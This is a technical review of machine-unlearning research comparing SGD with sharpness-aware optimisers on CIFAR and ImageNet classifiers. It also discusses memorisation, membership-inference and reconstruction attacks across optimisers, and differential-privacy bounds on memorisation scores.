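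It is also unclear how far apart the forget and retain examples should be after unlearning. A retrained model should place a cat image from the forget set near the cats in the retain set, so pushing the forget examples further away could be a sign of over-forgetting. Tang and Khanna give no entanglement score for the retrained model, so there is no target to compare the unlearned models with.

Flatness was measured as the share of weight shifts, in two directions, that kept the loss within half a standard deviation of its original value. A higher share means a flatter loss landscape. Unlearning usually made the landscape sharper, though the ASAM models mostly stayed flatter than the SGD ones.

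However, flatness did not predict the score. On the medium-memorisation set, the all-ASAM model was flatter but had a ToW of 79.3, against 83.3 for the all-SGD model. Flatness also depends on which data is used to compute the loss. *CoUn* (2025) points out that training on the retain set tends to find minima that are flat for that set but are not guaranteed to be flat for the forget set.

### Running time

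ASAM computes a second gradient, which nearly doubled NegGrad's running time on CIFAR-100. Tang and Khanna gave both optimisers the same number of passes through the data, so ASAM used about twice as much computation as SGD.

A variant called momentum SAM avoids most of the extra computation by taking its uphill direction from a running average of past gradients. It added only 14% to NegGrad's running time and raised the average ToW of an SGD-trained model from 81.8 to 86.2, more than ASAM did. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit. The variant was less reliable in other settings. Starting from an ASAM-trained model, it improved NegGrad by less than half a point, and with SalUn it gained about half as much as ASAM.

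### Flatness in other groups' work

Other groups have used flatness to improve unlearning. For example, *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) does so for language models. The results for image models are encouraging, but they do not all support the same explanation.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, compared networks before and after "grokking", a sudden improvement on unseen data long after a network seems to have finished learning. They removed 15% or 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes. With SCRUB on a ResNet, the grokked network ended with test accuracy 8 to 9 points higher and forget accuracy 6 to 8 points lower. They attribute this to a flatter loss landscape and to less overlap between the gradients of the forget and retain sets. Training with SAM gave some of the same benefit without the five to six times longer training that grokking required.

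Before unlearning, the grokked network labelled every retain and forget image correctly, whereas the earlier network labelled only 79% of the retain images and 86% of the forget images correctly. The grokked network therefore fitted its training data no less closely, and the experiment is better evidence that flatness, or better-organised features, helps unlearning than that memorising less does. Some of the extra forgetting also looks excessive. In a smaller network, grokking lowered SCRUB's forget accuracy from 25.1% to 3.7% after the removal of 15% of each class, but a model retrained on the other 85% should still recognise many of the removed images.

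Flatness can also guide the choice of which weights to change. In *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) corrected 2,500 randomly flipped labels among 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by updating a single layer. The method section selects the layer where the training loss is flattest, although the abstract gives the opposite rule. Test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 85.2% from updating the last layer and 84.0% from continuing to train the whole network on the clean data. The gains are small, and the task is to replace wrong labels, which is easier to check than removing correctly labelled pictures.

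Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, measured sharpness separately for each forget example. In their data, the background nearly always predicts the class, as with waterbirds photographed over water. A network can classify most of these pictures from the background alone, and their loss is flat. The few pictures with a misleading background have a sharper loss. Kwon and colleagues used this difference to split the forget set, then updated the weights used to recognise the bird separately from those used to recognise the background.

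They aimed to remove a whole class, so the correct forget accuracy was zero. On the bird photographs, their method reached 6.9%, while gradient ascent on the forget set alone left 35.0%, and both methods kept retain accuracy above 99%. On another data set, forget accuracy fell from 22.3% to 7.7%, but retain accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 91.8%. In their experiments, the examples with the flattest loss were the hardest to forget, because the network had learned them through a pattern that many other pictures shared.

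## Forget, retain and test accuracy measured under SGD and SAM

The ToW score combines forget, retain and test accuracy into one number, so SAM can have the higher average score even where SGD forgets more. Tang and Khanna also published the three accuracies separately, so one can calculate how much more SGD forgot and how much retain and test accuracy it lost.

### The experiment

The experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained for 200 passes through CIFAR-100 or 150 through ImageNet. The main results use one original model for each combination of training optimiser and data set. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 77.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. On ImageNet, it was 75.0% with SGD and 76.2% with SAM.

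The high forget set contains the images with the highest memorisation scores, the low set contains those with the lowest, and the medium set contains those with scores closest to 0.5. Each set has 3,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 60,000 for ImageNet.

Every unlearning run lasted ten passes through the retain set, during which NegGrad used each CIFAR-100 forget image about 157 times and each ImageNet forget image about 200 times. The SGD and SAM runs in each pair used the same step size (0.02 for NegGrad), batch size and retain weight, and differed only in SAM's uphill move.

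### What SGD gained and what it cost

These are the results for NegGrad, starting from the models trained with SGD:

| Forget set | Unlearning optimiser | Forget | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, high | SGD | 12.9% | 92.9% | 68.2% |
| | SAM | 19.0% | 98.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | SGD | 60.3% | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| | SAM | 80.1% | 98.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, high | SGD | 25.1% | 88.8% | 71.8% |
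| | SAM | 29.9% | 91.0% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, medium | SGD | 56.9% | 88.8% | 71.4% |
| | SAM | 63.0% | 91.4% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, low | SGD | 99.6% | 87.8% | 71.9% |
| | SAM | 99.8% | 90.2% | 74.2% |

SGD has the lower forget accuracy in all five pairs, and also the lower retain and test accuracy. Dividing the losses by the extra forgetting gives a price for each additional point:

| Forget set | Extra forgetting by SGD (points) | Retain accuracy lost per point | Test accuracy lost per point |
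|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, high | 6.1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 19.8 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, high | 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, medium | 6.1 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, low | 0.2 | 12 | 11 |

Percentages understate SGD's additional errors on the retain set, which is much larger than the forget set. On the high CIFAR-100 set, SGD misclassified about 180 more forget images and about 2,600 more retain images than SAM did.

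If SGD were fitting private details, each extra point of forgetting should lose the least accuracy on other data when the high set is forgotten. On CIFAR-100, it loses about three times as much with the high set as with the medium set. Part of the reason may be that SAM had already made the model forget most of the high set's labels, and the last few points of forgetting are usually the hardest to achieve.

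SGD also did about the same damage across forget sets. On ImageNet, its retain accuracy was 88.8%, 88.8% and 87.8% for the three sets. On the low CIFAR-100 set, SGD forgot almost nothing, leaving forget accuracy at 97.8%, but it reduced retain accuracy to 91.1% and test accuracy to 65.7%, its lowest test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

The step size may be responsible for much of this. During the original training, Tang and Khanna gradually reduced it towards zero, which lets the weights settle into a minimum. For NegGrad, they then raised it to 0.02 and held it there. Steps of that size could unsettle the weights under any objective, and SAM may be less affected by them. Running SGD on the retain set alone with the same step size would test this. If test accuracy also fell to about 66%, the forgetting would not be the cause of the drop.

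### Changing the training optimiser

The runs above all start from models trained with SGD. On the high CIFAR-100 set, the four combinations of training and unlearning optimiser gave these forget accuracies:

| | Unlearning with SGD | Unlearning with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Training with SGD | 12.9% | 19.0% |
| Training with SAM | 22.4% | 36.8% |

SGD gives lower forget accuracy than SAM at both the training and unlearning stages, and here the training stage matters more. Using SAM instead of SGD for unlearning raises forget accuracy by 6 points if the model was trained with SGD and by 14 if it was trained with SAM. Using SAM instead of SGD for training raises it by about 10 points if unlearning uses SGD and about 18 if unlearning uses SAM.

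The training effect is also harder to explain as a trade-off between forgetting and retained accuracy. When SGD unlearned from the SAM-trained model, the model forgot less than in the all-SGD run, and its retain accuracy (91.8%) and test accuracy (66.2%) were also lower. On the medium set, the two runs ended with similar retain accuracy (93.7% against 93.2%) and test accuracy (66.9% against 66.2%), but forget accuracy was 72.2% for the SAM-trained model and 60.3% for the SGD-trained one.

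The pattern does not extend to every sharpness-aware optimiser. Training with ASAM at the small radius and then unlearning with SGD gave a forget accuracy of 11.4% on the high set and 58.4% on the medium set, both slightly lower than for the SGD-trained model. Retain accuracy was one to two points higher. At the large radius, forget accuracy rose to 15.3% and 69.2%. Only one original model was trained with each optimiser, so some of these differences may come from the particular training run.

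On ImageNet, the training optimiser hardly mattered. The four combinations on the high set were:

| | Unlearning with SGD | Unlearning with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Training with SGD | 25.1% | 29.9% |
| Training with SAM | 26.5% | 31.6% |

Training with small-radius ASAM lowered the SGD figure to 24.1%, while the large radius raised it to 26.3%. The unlearning optimiser therefore has an effect on both data sets, but the training optimiser has a large effect only on CIFAR-100.

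### Low forget accuracy from a broken model

SCRUB on the low CIFAR-100 set is the plainest warning against ranking optimisers by forget accuracy. Starting from the SGD-trained model, it gave:

| Unlearning optimiser | Forget | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 32.6% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| ASAM | 99.9% | 99.7% | 73.6% |

SGD beat SAM by 67 points on forget accuracy, where lower is better, because it misclassified most images of every kind. It was still right about forget images nearly twice as often as about the rest. The severity of the collapse depended on the original model. When that model had been trained with large-radius ASAM, SCRUB with SGD still scored 66.3% on the retain set and 56.0% on test data. Accuracy also collapsed on CIFAR-10, where SCRUB with SGD reduced a SAM-trained model to about 15% on all three measures, compared with 10% for guessing.

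*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that predict the properties of materials. Raising the error on removed data could make predictions on other data worse, so a higher error alone did not show that unlearning had succeeded.

### Other methods and smaller data sets

SGD's lower forget accuracy is not peculiar to NegGrad. From the SGD-trained CIFAR-100 model, SGD gave lower forget, retain and test accuracy than large-radius ASAM with all five methods on all three forget sets. (For NegGrad on the low set, the difference in forget accuracy was a single image.) The medium set shows the pattern, with the SGD figure before the ASAM one:

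| Method | Forget | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 37.1 / 38.7 | 79.3 / 81.7 | 62.5 / 63.5 |
| SalUn | 40.7 / 48.2 | 82.4 / 91.6 | 60.5 / 66.2 |
| L1-Sparse | 36.8 / 41.5 | 67.9 / 74.1 | 58.0 / 62.0 |
| SCRUB | 81.4 / 85.1 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 74.3 / 75.5 |

L1-Sparse matters most for the overfitting explanation because it never trains on the forget set, so SGD cannot have overfitted to those images there. Yet SGD ended with forget accuracy nearly five points lower than ASAM, and it lost six more points on the retain set and four more on test data. General damage to the model can therefore produce the same pattern of accuracies that Tang and Khanna attribute to overfitting under NegGrad.

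Random labelling behaved similarly on ImageNet. For the low set, it reached 98.6% forget accuracy and 85.7% retain accuracy with SGD, compared with 99.4% and 88.5% with ASAM. The optimiser made little difference to SalUn, whose retain accuracy on the same set was 92.0% with SGD and 92.1% with ASAM.

The smaller experiments used random forget sets and smaller ResNets. With NegGrad and an SGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, SGD gave 93.9% forget accuracy and 90.5% test accuracy, while ASAM gave 95.8% and 92.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, SGD improved forgetting by 2.6 points but reduced retain accuracy by 6.6 points and test accuracy by 4.0 points, a much worse trade-off than on the full ImageNet.

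Tiny-ImageNet also shows a clear reversal. Starting from a SAM-trained model and using the same settings, NegGrad left forget accuracy at 99.2% with SGD but lowered it to 62.8% with ASAM. ASAM also reduced test accuracy from 62.5% to 55.2%. SGD may have forgotten so little because gradient ascent starts slowly when a model is very confident about its training images, as the loss derivative is then close to zero. Ten passes at a small step size may have been too few to get past this slow start.

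The experiment on the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, used AdamW as the base optimiser instead of SGD. AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The experiment therefore compares AdamW with and without the sharpness-aware move. Test accuracy before unlearning was only about 57%. Adding ASAM to NegGrad raised ToW from 80.4 to 82.9 on the high set but lowered it from 84.4 to 83.4 on the low set. One cannot tell from these scores which optimiser had the lower forget accuracy.

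### Equal settings and equal amounts of unlearning

Giving both optimisers the same settings is a reasonable way to isolate SAM's uphill move, but it does not make them unlearn equally strongly. Any unlearning method can forget more if it takes larger steps, runs for longer or gives the retain set less weight, though this usually damages the model more. Each optimiser therefore has a curve of outcomes, from light unlearning with little damage to heavy unlearning with a lot. A single run gives one point on that curve, so SGD may show more forgetting simply because its point is nearer the heavy end.

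The published results for ASAM look consistent with this. On the medium CIFAR-100 set, starting from the SGD-trained model, NegGrad gave:

| Unlearning optimiser | Forget | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 60.3% | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| ASAM, radius 0.1 | 62.6% | 94.1% | 67.0% |
| ASAM, radius 1.0 | 69.5% | 96.8% | 69.8% |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 80.1% | 98.9% | 72.2% |

All three accuracies rise together down the table. Plain SGD with a smaller step size might well produce a similar table, in which case SAM would amount to gentler unlearning. Alternatively, SAM might do less damage than SGD for the same amount of forgetting, or more. These possibilities can't be distinguished with only one result for each of the four optimisers.

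A few pairs of runs end close together on one measure, but the better optimiser varies between pairs. On Tiny-ImageNet, SCRUB reached a forget accuracy of 58.1% with SGD and 57.7% with ASAM, but with ASAM, retain accuracy was 5.9 points higher and test accuracy 3.3 points higher. Random labelling on the high CIFAR-100 set, starting from the model trained with small-radius ASAM, reached a forget accuracy of 8.4% with both optimisers. Retain and test accuracy were again higher with ASAM, by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

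The SCRUB results on the high CIFAR-100 set suggest the opposite. Retain accuracy was almost perfect under both optimisers. SGD's forget accuracy was about nine points lower than ASAM's (44.6% against 53.5%), while its test accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. That is a much better trade-off than SGD achieved with NegGrad, although the comparison is imperfect because test accuracy still differs between the optimisers. ASAM might have been able to reduce forget accuracy by the same nine points while losing less than 1.5 points of test accuracy, but the experiment did not test this.

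### Comparing at matched utility

A test of which optimiser forgets more would start SGD and SAM from the same original model and trace a curve for each. For SGD, this means varying the step size, α and the number of steps, and saving the model at intervals. For SAM, it also means varying the radius. Both should get the same number of tuning runs, since an optimiser with more runs is more likely to find a good setting.

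The researcher would then use images held out for this purpose to pick models with equal retain and test accuracy, and compare their forget accuracy. Both measures need to match because SAM tends to improve test accuracy in ordinary training, so matching test accuracy alone could hide a difference on the retain set. On the high CIFAR-100 set, for example, suppose that SAM with a lower α matched SGD's retain accuracy of 92.9% and test accuracy of 68.2%. SGD would have a real advantage at that level of utility if SAM's forget accuracy were still well above SGD's 12.9%, but SAM would forget better if its figure were below that. Tang and Khanna's sweep of α comes close to this design, but they plotted the results as ToW, which combines accuracies that this comparison needs separately.

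*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses less computation to match two models after unlearning. It averages each unlearned model's weights with the original's, adjusting the mixture until performance on the remaining data returns to a chosen level, and then compares how much of the removed text each model can still reproduce. Before matching, gradient ascent removed more text, while negative preference optimisation, a gentler method, preserved more of everything else. After matching, negative preference optimisation performed better, because gradient ascent's apparent advantage had come from unlearning more aggressively.

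The same procedure could work on the ResNet-50 models without another full unlearning run. One would mix the SGD-unlearned model with its original until retain and test accuracy matched SAM's, then check whether forget accuracy was still below 19.0%. Averaged image classifiers often need their internal activation statistics recomputed, but that takes little time. The result would depend on how well averaging undoes damage, so tracing the full curves would be more convincing.

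In *Compared to What?*, a study of small language models, Kaleem (2026) instead sets limits that every model must meet. Forget accuracy had to be at most 15%, retain accuracy at least 80% of its original value, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, at most 1.2 times its original value. Kaleem kept the earliest saved model that met all three limits. Gradient difference, which combines ascent and descent as NegGrad does, never met them all. On one model it reached 8% forget accuracy, but perplexity had by then risen to 1.4 times its original value. Limits like these exclude broken models such as the SCRUB one, but they are too loose to separate SGD from SAM because two models can both pass and still differ by many points of retain accuracy.

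*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) matches its competing runs more closely. They share a starting model, data order and all SGD settings, and their forget accuracies must agree to within 0.25 points. Two losses for protecting the retain set ended 0.02 points apart in forget accuracy and 0.03 points apart in test accuracy. Comparing two optimisers in the same way would be nearly the experiment needed here, though each would need separate tuning to reach the same forget accuracy.

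None of these studies compares SGD with SAM, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published such a comparison at matched utility.

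## Whether SGD memorises more than other optimisers during training

On the high-memorisation CIFAR-100 set, models trained with SAM forgot less than models trained with SGD, possibly because the two optimisers memorise different amounts during training. In theory, SAM fits less of the noise in its training images. But Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, published at ICLR 2026, found that models trained with SAM memorise more and reveal more about their training data. Rajiv Khanna co-wrote this paper and, with Tang, the unlearning paper, so the conflict is partly within one research group.

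### What the noise theorem covers

The signal-and-noise model of Chen and colleagues also includes wrong labels, which occur with a small probability p. SGD fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Its test error still comes close to p, the lowest possible, when the signal is strong, but is at least p + 0.1 when the signal is weak. Training with SAM first and then SGD brings test error close to p even for much weaker signals.

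The final SGD stage drives the training loss towards zero, so the network fits the wrong labels too. A network that had not trained on a mislabelled image would predict its true label, so the image would have a memorisation score near 1 with or without the SAM stage. The theorem shows that SAM keeps noise from spoiling predictions on new images, but not that the finished model memorises each training image less.

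### Membership inference against SAM

Kim and colleagues attacked models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, shopping records (Purchase-100), hospital discharge records (Texas-100) and photographs of retinas (EyePacs). In their simplest attack, they guessed that an example was in the training data if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also used a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The attacker trains many shadow models, some with a given example and some without it, fits a bell curve to the outputs of each group, and checks which curve better matches the target model's output. They trained models on 256 random halves of each data set and measured how many training examples LiRA identified when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the examples left out of training.

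| Data | Test accuracy, SGD / SAM | Confidence attack accuracy, SGD / SAM | Caught by LiRA, SGD / SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 81.6% | 77.2% / 79.1% | 27.0% / 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% / 96.7% | 59.4% / 61.6% | 8.8% / 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 | 85.5% / 85.5% | 66.8% / 67.3% | 1.4% / 1.6% |
| Texas-100 | 50.8% / 51.3% | 65.2% / 66.6% | 6.9% / 8.2% |
| EyePacs | 73.7% / 75.4% | 73.4% / 77.1% | – |

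(The test accuracies belong to the models in the confidence attack. The LiRA models trained on less data and were less accurate.)

The differences are mostly small, but nearly all are in the same direction. Three other threshold attacks and a second shadow-model attack gave similar results, with two tiny exceptions on Texas-100. The pattern also held for two other network designs. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best attack was right 74.3% of the time against the model trained with SGD and 77.5% against the one trained with SAM, although their test accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

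Kim and colleagues then built an optimiser designed to find sharp minima. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the accuracy of the confidence attack to 59.7% and test accuracy to 76.1%. They take this as evidence that flatness increases leakage. However, the optimiser minimises the training loss minus 0.68 times the highest loss nearby, which leaves about a third of the usual pressure to fit the data, and a looser fit could reduce leakage even without sharper minima.

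### The variance proof

A membership attack can become more accurate because the model's outputs on its training examples become more distinctive, or because the model becomes less confident about unseen examples. Kim and colleagues found that SGD produced more extremely confident predictions on unseen images, both right and wrong, than SAM did. A threshold attack misclassifies those images as training data, so it produces fewer false positives against SAM.

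They support this explanation with a proof for a linear model, f(x) = θᵀx, that has far more weights than training examples. Many choices of θ then fit the data exactly. SGD is represented by the θ that minimises θᵀθ, and SAM by the one that minimises θᵀ(I + ηΣ)θ. Σ is the covariance of the whole population from which the data comes, and η sets the penalty on sharp directions. The output on an unseen example has mean zero and variance

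σ² = θᵀΣθ

As η increases from zero, the variance changes at the rate

dσ²/dη = −2‖(I − P)Σθ‖²

where P projects onto the directions that the training examples span. The rate is negative unless Σθ lies entirely within those directions, so a small penalty reduces the variance. The outputs on the training examples stay equal to their labels. Any threshold therefore catches just as many training examples as before and wrongly accuses fewer unseen ones. A similar argument covers likelihood ratio attacks.

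Both models in the proof fit the training data equally well, so the result does not depend on SAM memorising more. The proof also does not apply to SAM as people run it. In a linear model with squared loss, SGD and SAM starting from zero only add multiples of the training examples to θ. Exactly one such combination fits every label, so if both optimisers reach a perfect fit, they reach the same θ. The proof creates a difference by using the population covariance, which SAM does not have access to. With the covariance of the training data instead, (I − P)Σθ is zero and the difference disappears. The theorem illustrates how lower variance would increase leakage, but the evidence that SAM lowers the variance comes from the experiments.

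### Memorisation scores under SAM

Kim and colleagues also estimated memorisation scores for SAM on CIFAR-100, using Feldman and Zhang's method, and compared them with the published scores for SGD. Under SAM, fewer images had scores near zero and more were spread across the rest of the range. Among the tiger images, SAM memorised close-ups of heads, tigers in water and groups of tigers more strongly than SGD.

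They then measured influence, which is how much training on a particular image raises a model's chance of labelling a particular test image correctly. Under SGD, the most influential training images were concentrated near the top of the memorisation scale. Under SAM, images with memorisation scores of about 0.6 to 0.85 had more influence than they did under SGD.

To find out where SAM's extra test accuracy came from, Kim and colleagues grouped the test images by how many training images each prediction depended on. For each test image, they rescaled the influences of the training images in its class to sum to 1 and computed

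−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share belonging to training image j. A low value means that a few training images account for most of the influence. SAM gained most on the roughly 1,900 test images with the lowest values, such as a white tiger or a bicycle surrounded by people. SGD was very slightly better on typical images, whose predictions did not depend on any single training image.

The SAM memorisation scores come from Kim and colleagues' own training runs, while the SGD scores come from Feldman and Zhang's. This weakens the comparison, because a different network or training schedule could shift the scores even if the optimiser had no effect.

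The average memorisation score over the training set equals training accuracy minus held-out accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' LiRA experiment, CIFAR-100 models reached 67.7% test accuracy with SGD and 69.1% with SAM. If both optimisers fitted their training data completely, the average scores would be about 0.32 for SGD and 0.31 for SAM. SAM could therefore have the higher average only if SGD had left some of the training data unfitted.

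SAM might still memorise certain images more than SGD does. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), warns against equating memorisation with the gap between training and test performance, partly because an average doesn't show which examples were memorised. But if SAM has the lower average, any higher scores for white tigers must be outweighed by lower scores for other images.

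The LiRA models could provide a fair comparison without further training. Each image was in the training data of about half of the 256 models, so one could calculate its memorisation score under each optimiser from runs with the same design.

### Random noise and rare patterns

The two papers are compatible if SAM resists random noise and wrong labels but learns rare, genuine patterns. In Chen and colleagues' data, everything except the one shared signal is noise. The data contain no rare, genuine patterns, such as a white tiger, so the theorem does not rule out SAM learning them well.

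Kim and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that if SAM were memorising noise, scores would increase mainly at the top of the scale, where mislabelled and very odd images tend to be. But the score cannot exceed 1, so a mislabelled image that already scores close to 1 under SGD can barely score higher under SAM. The lack of an increase there is therefore weak evidence about whether SAM memorises noise. If SAM resisted wrong labels, those scores would fall, which would require the model to leave some wrong labels unfitted.

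It is also unclear how SAM would distinguish mislabelled images from useful examples of rare groups, because Usynin and colleagues point out that the two are statistically indistinguishable during training. The uphill move that suppresses noise could suppress a rare pattern too. Suppose five of 50,000 training images share a pattern. If a batch of 128 contains one of them, the chance that it contains another is only about 1%, so within the batch the pattern usually looks like noise specific to one image. The common signal survives the uphill move because it appears with both signs, but a white coat that appears only on tigers has just one sign and isn't protected in this way. The move might not suppress a weak pattern, because it changes a filter's response in proportion to the square of the pattern's size, but Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case.

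Kim and colleagues prove a theorem about rare groups. In their model, one feature identifies most members of a class but points to the wrong class for a minority, with a strength B that varies between examples. A second feature identifies the minority correctly, and the model has learned it with strength A. The model labels a new minority example correctly when A is greater than B, so its accuracy on the minority is P(B < A), which improves as A grows. But the theorem compares any two models that fit their training data, and does not prove that SAM produces a larger A than SGD.

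Their evidence on this point is a two-dimensional simulation in which one class has a large cluster and a small one. When the small cluster had few examples, SAM's boundary was closer to the best possible one than SGD's. When it had enough examples, the two boundaries matched.

*Forget Sharpness* (Vani, Tung et al., 2024) suggests another reason why SAM might learn rare patterns. It proposes that the uphill move temporarily discards a model's undesirable biases, which makes the gradient at the shifted point more useful for learning. For example, if the model identified tigers by their orange coats and the move discarded that bias, SAM would have to learn other features. A version of the move that targets biases in the model's outputs beat standard SAM on ImageNet, even though it sometimes ended at sharper minima. Flatness may therefore not be what makes SAM generalise better.

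The distinction between noise and rare patterns matters for removal requests. Data withdrawn for privacy reasons, such as a photograph or a hospital scan, is usually genuine and correctly labelled. Many such records are typical of their class and barely memorised. The strongly memorised ones are mostly rare, and SAM may memorise such examples more. SAM's supposed resistance to wrong labels would matter more when a developer is cleaning up mislabelled or poisoned data.

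### A contrary result on CIFAR-10

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, also used LiRA to compare SGD with SAM, and found that SAM leaked less. They tracked each CIFAR-10 image over 160 epochs of training. An image counted as highly exposed if the attack correctly identified it as a training image in more than two thirds of the models trained on it, and wrongly did so in fewer than a third of the models not trained on it. The share of images that moved from low to high exposure between checkpoints peaked at 2.7% with SGD and 0.9% with SAM. By the end of training, LiRA did little better than chance on most images with SAM.

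Chen, Wang and colleagues used 20 shadow models, so their figures for each image rest on about ten models that trained on it and ten that did not. Kim and colleagues used 256 half-data splits and a network four times as wide. A narrower network might fit its training data less completely under SAM, which would make training examples harder to recognise. But Chen, Wang and colleagues report a lower loss for SAM than for SGD during training, which makes this explanation less likely.

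Kim and colleagues' evidence covers more data sets and attacks, but the disagreement on CIFAR-10 means we cannot assume that SAM always leaks more. Running both networks with the same number of shadow models and the same final training loss would show whether the network or the attack causes the disagreement.

### Adam and Muon

An attacker who has a model's weights can sometimes recover its training images. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses this attack to compare SGD with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and with Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across its directions.

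For the simple networks in the study, long training with SGD brings the weights, up to scale, close to

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

This is the same kind of sum that Melamed and colleagues use, with one term for each training image xᵢ. The attacker knows θ and searches for images that satisfy the equation.

The equations for SGD, Muon and Adam contain different amounts of information about the weights. For a network with p weights, the SGD equation depends on p − 1 independent quantities. The Muon equation typically depends on m + n − 2 quantities for each m × n weight matrix, or 1,998 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The optimiser-dependent part of the Adam equation contains only the positions and signs of the largest weights.

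Habani and colleagues trained each network on 500 images and scored the 30 best reconstructions for similarity to the originals. They considered a reconstruction recognisable if it scored above 0.4.

| Data | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Muon leaked the most even though its equation contains less information than SGD's. Habani and colleagues attribute this to training speed, because the equations hold only after very long training. Muon and Adam reduced the loss to about 10⁻⁷ within 10,000 steps, while SGD needed a million. They also trained networks with all three optimisers to a loss below 10⁻⁸ on 100 CIFAR-10 images and added a penalty for impossible pixel values to the attack. SGD then reached 0.62 and Muon 0.70, while Adam stayed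 at 0.15. In one deeper network trained on 500 images, SGD and Muon both scored about 0.42.

Adam's low scores show that it resists this particular attack, but not that it memorises less as measured by the memorisation score, since all three networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. A different attack might recover more. In the Muon networks, the first and last layers were trained with SGD.

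Chen, Wang and colleagues write that AdamW affects membership leakage much as SGD does, but their figures fit this poorly. With the same network and data set, the share of images that became highly exposed peaked at 13.9% with AdamW and 2.7% with SGD. The AdamW run lasted 400 passes through the data and the SGD run 160, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference.

Research on language models also associates Muon with memorisation. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small models with Muon and AdamW. Muon produced the better pretrained model, but lost its advantage when they fine-tuned both models on mathematics problems. An experiment on synthetic text suggested that Muon tends to learn by rote, which could hurt performance when there is too little data to reveal a general pattern.

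Better memory for individual facts can also be useful. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam does, and learns common and rare classes more evenly. This result resembles what Kim and colleagues propose for SAM. But Kim and colleagues did not test Adam or Muon, and Habani and colleagues did not test SAM, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking.

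### Batch size, learning rate and training time

The same optimiser can memorise very different amounts depending on its settings. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) used Adam to train on 200 artificial signal-and-noise examples. Training fitted every example with both large and small batches, but test error was above 0.5 with large batches and zero with small ones. The average memorisation score is the gap between training and held-out accuracy, so it would be more than 0.5 with large batches and about zero with small ones. The experiment does not show that batch size has the same effect under SGD.

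How much a model memorises also depends on how long it trains. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that image-generating models produce good new samples before they begin to reproduce their training data. Memorisation began later with larger training sets, in proportion to their size. Models trained with Adam went through the same two phases as those trained with SGD, but in far fewer steps. After the same number of steps, an Adam-trained model could therefore have memorised more simply because it was further along in training.

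Comparing learning rates has the same problem. A model that takes smaller steps needs more of them to reach the same training loss, so its training may end before it starts to memorise. Comparing models at the same training loss, as Habani and colleagues did in their later experiments, is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps.

### Differentially private SGD

Differentially private SGD limits memorisation by design. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, so no single example can move the weights very far. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, which hides each example's contribution.

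The resulting guarantee puts a ceiling on the memorisation score, r − q, where r and q are the probabilities of a correct label with and without training on the example. Differential privacy requires

r ≤ e^ε q + δ and 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − r) + δ

Combining the two inequalities gives

r − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

If δ is negligible, the score can be at most 0.05 when ε is 0.1 and at most 0.46 when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is above 0.999, so the guarantee by itself rules out almost no possible scores.

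The limit is tighter for examples that a model would rarely get right without training on them. With ε at 1, if models label a photograph correctly 20% of the time without training on it, training on it can raise that rate to at most 54%. If a picture of a cat is labelled "chair", and models not trained on it would call it a chair perhaps 1% of the time, the rate stays below 3% even after training on it.

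The guarantee applies equally to wrong labels and to rare, genuine examples. It prevents the model from memorising the mislabelled cat, but it also limits what the model can learn from the only white tiger in the data, so the model will probably be less accurate on other white tigers.

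## Whether memorised examples are easier or harder to remove

Even if SGD memorises more during training, that helps unlearning only if memorised examples are easier to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that the most memorised examples were the hardest to unlearn. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, argue that stronger memorisation makes forgetting easier. (Khanna also co-wrote the papers on SAM's unlearning and its privacy risks.)

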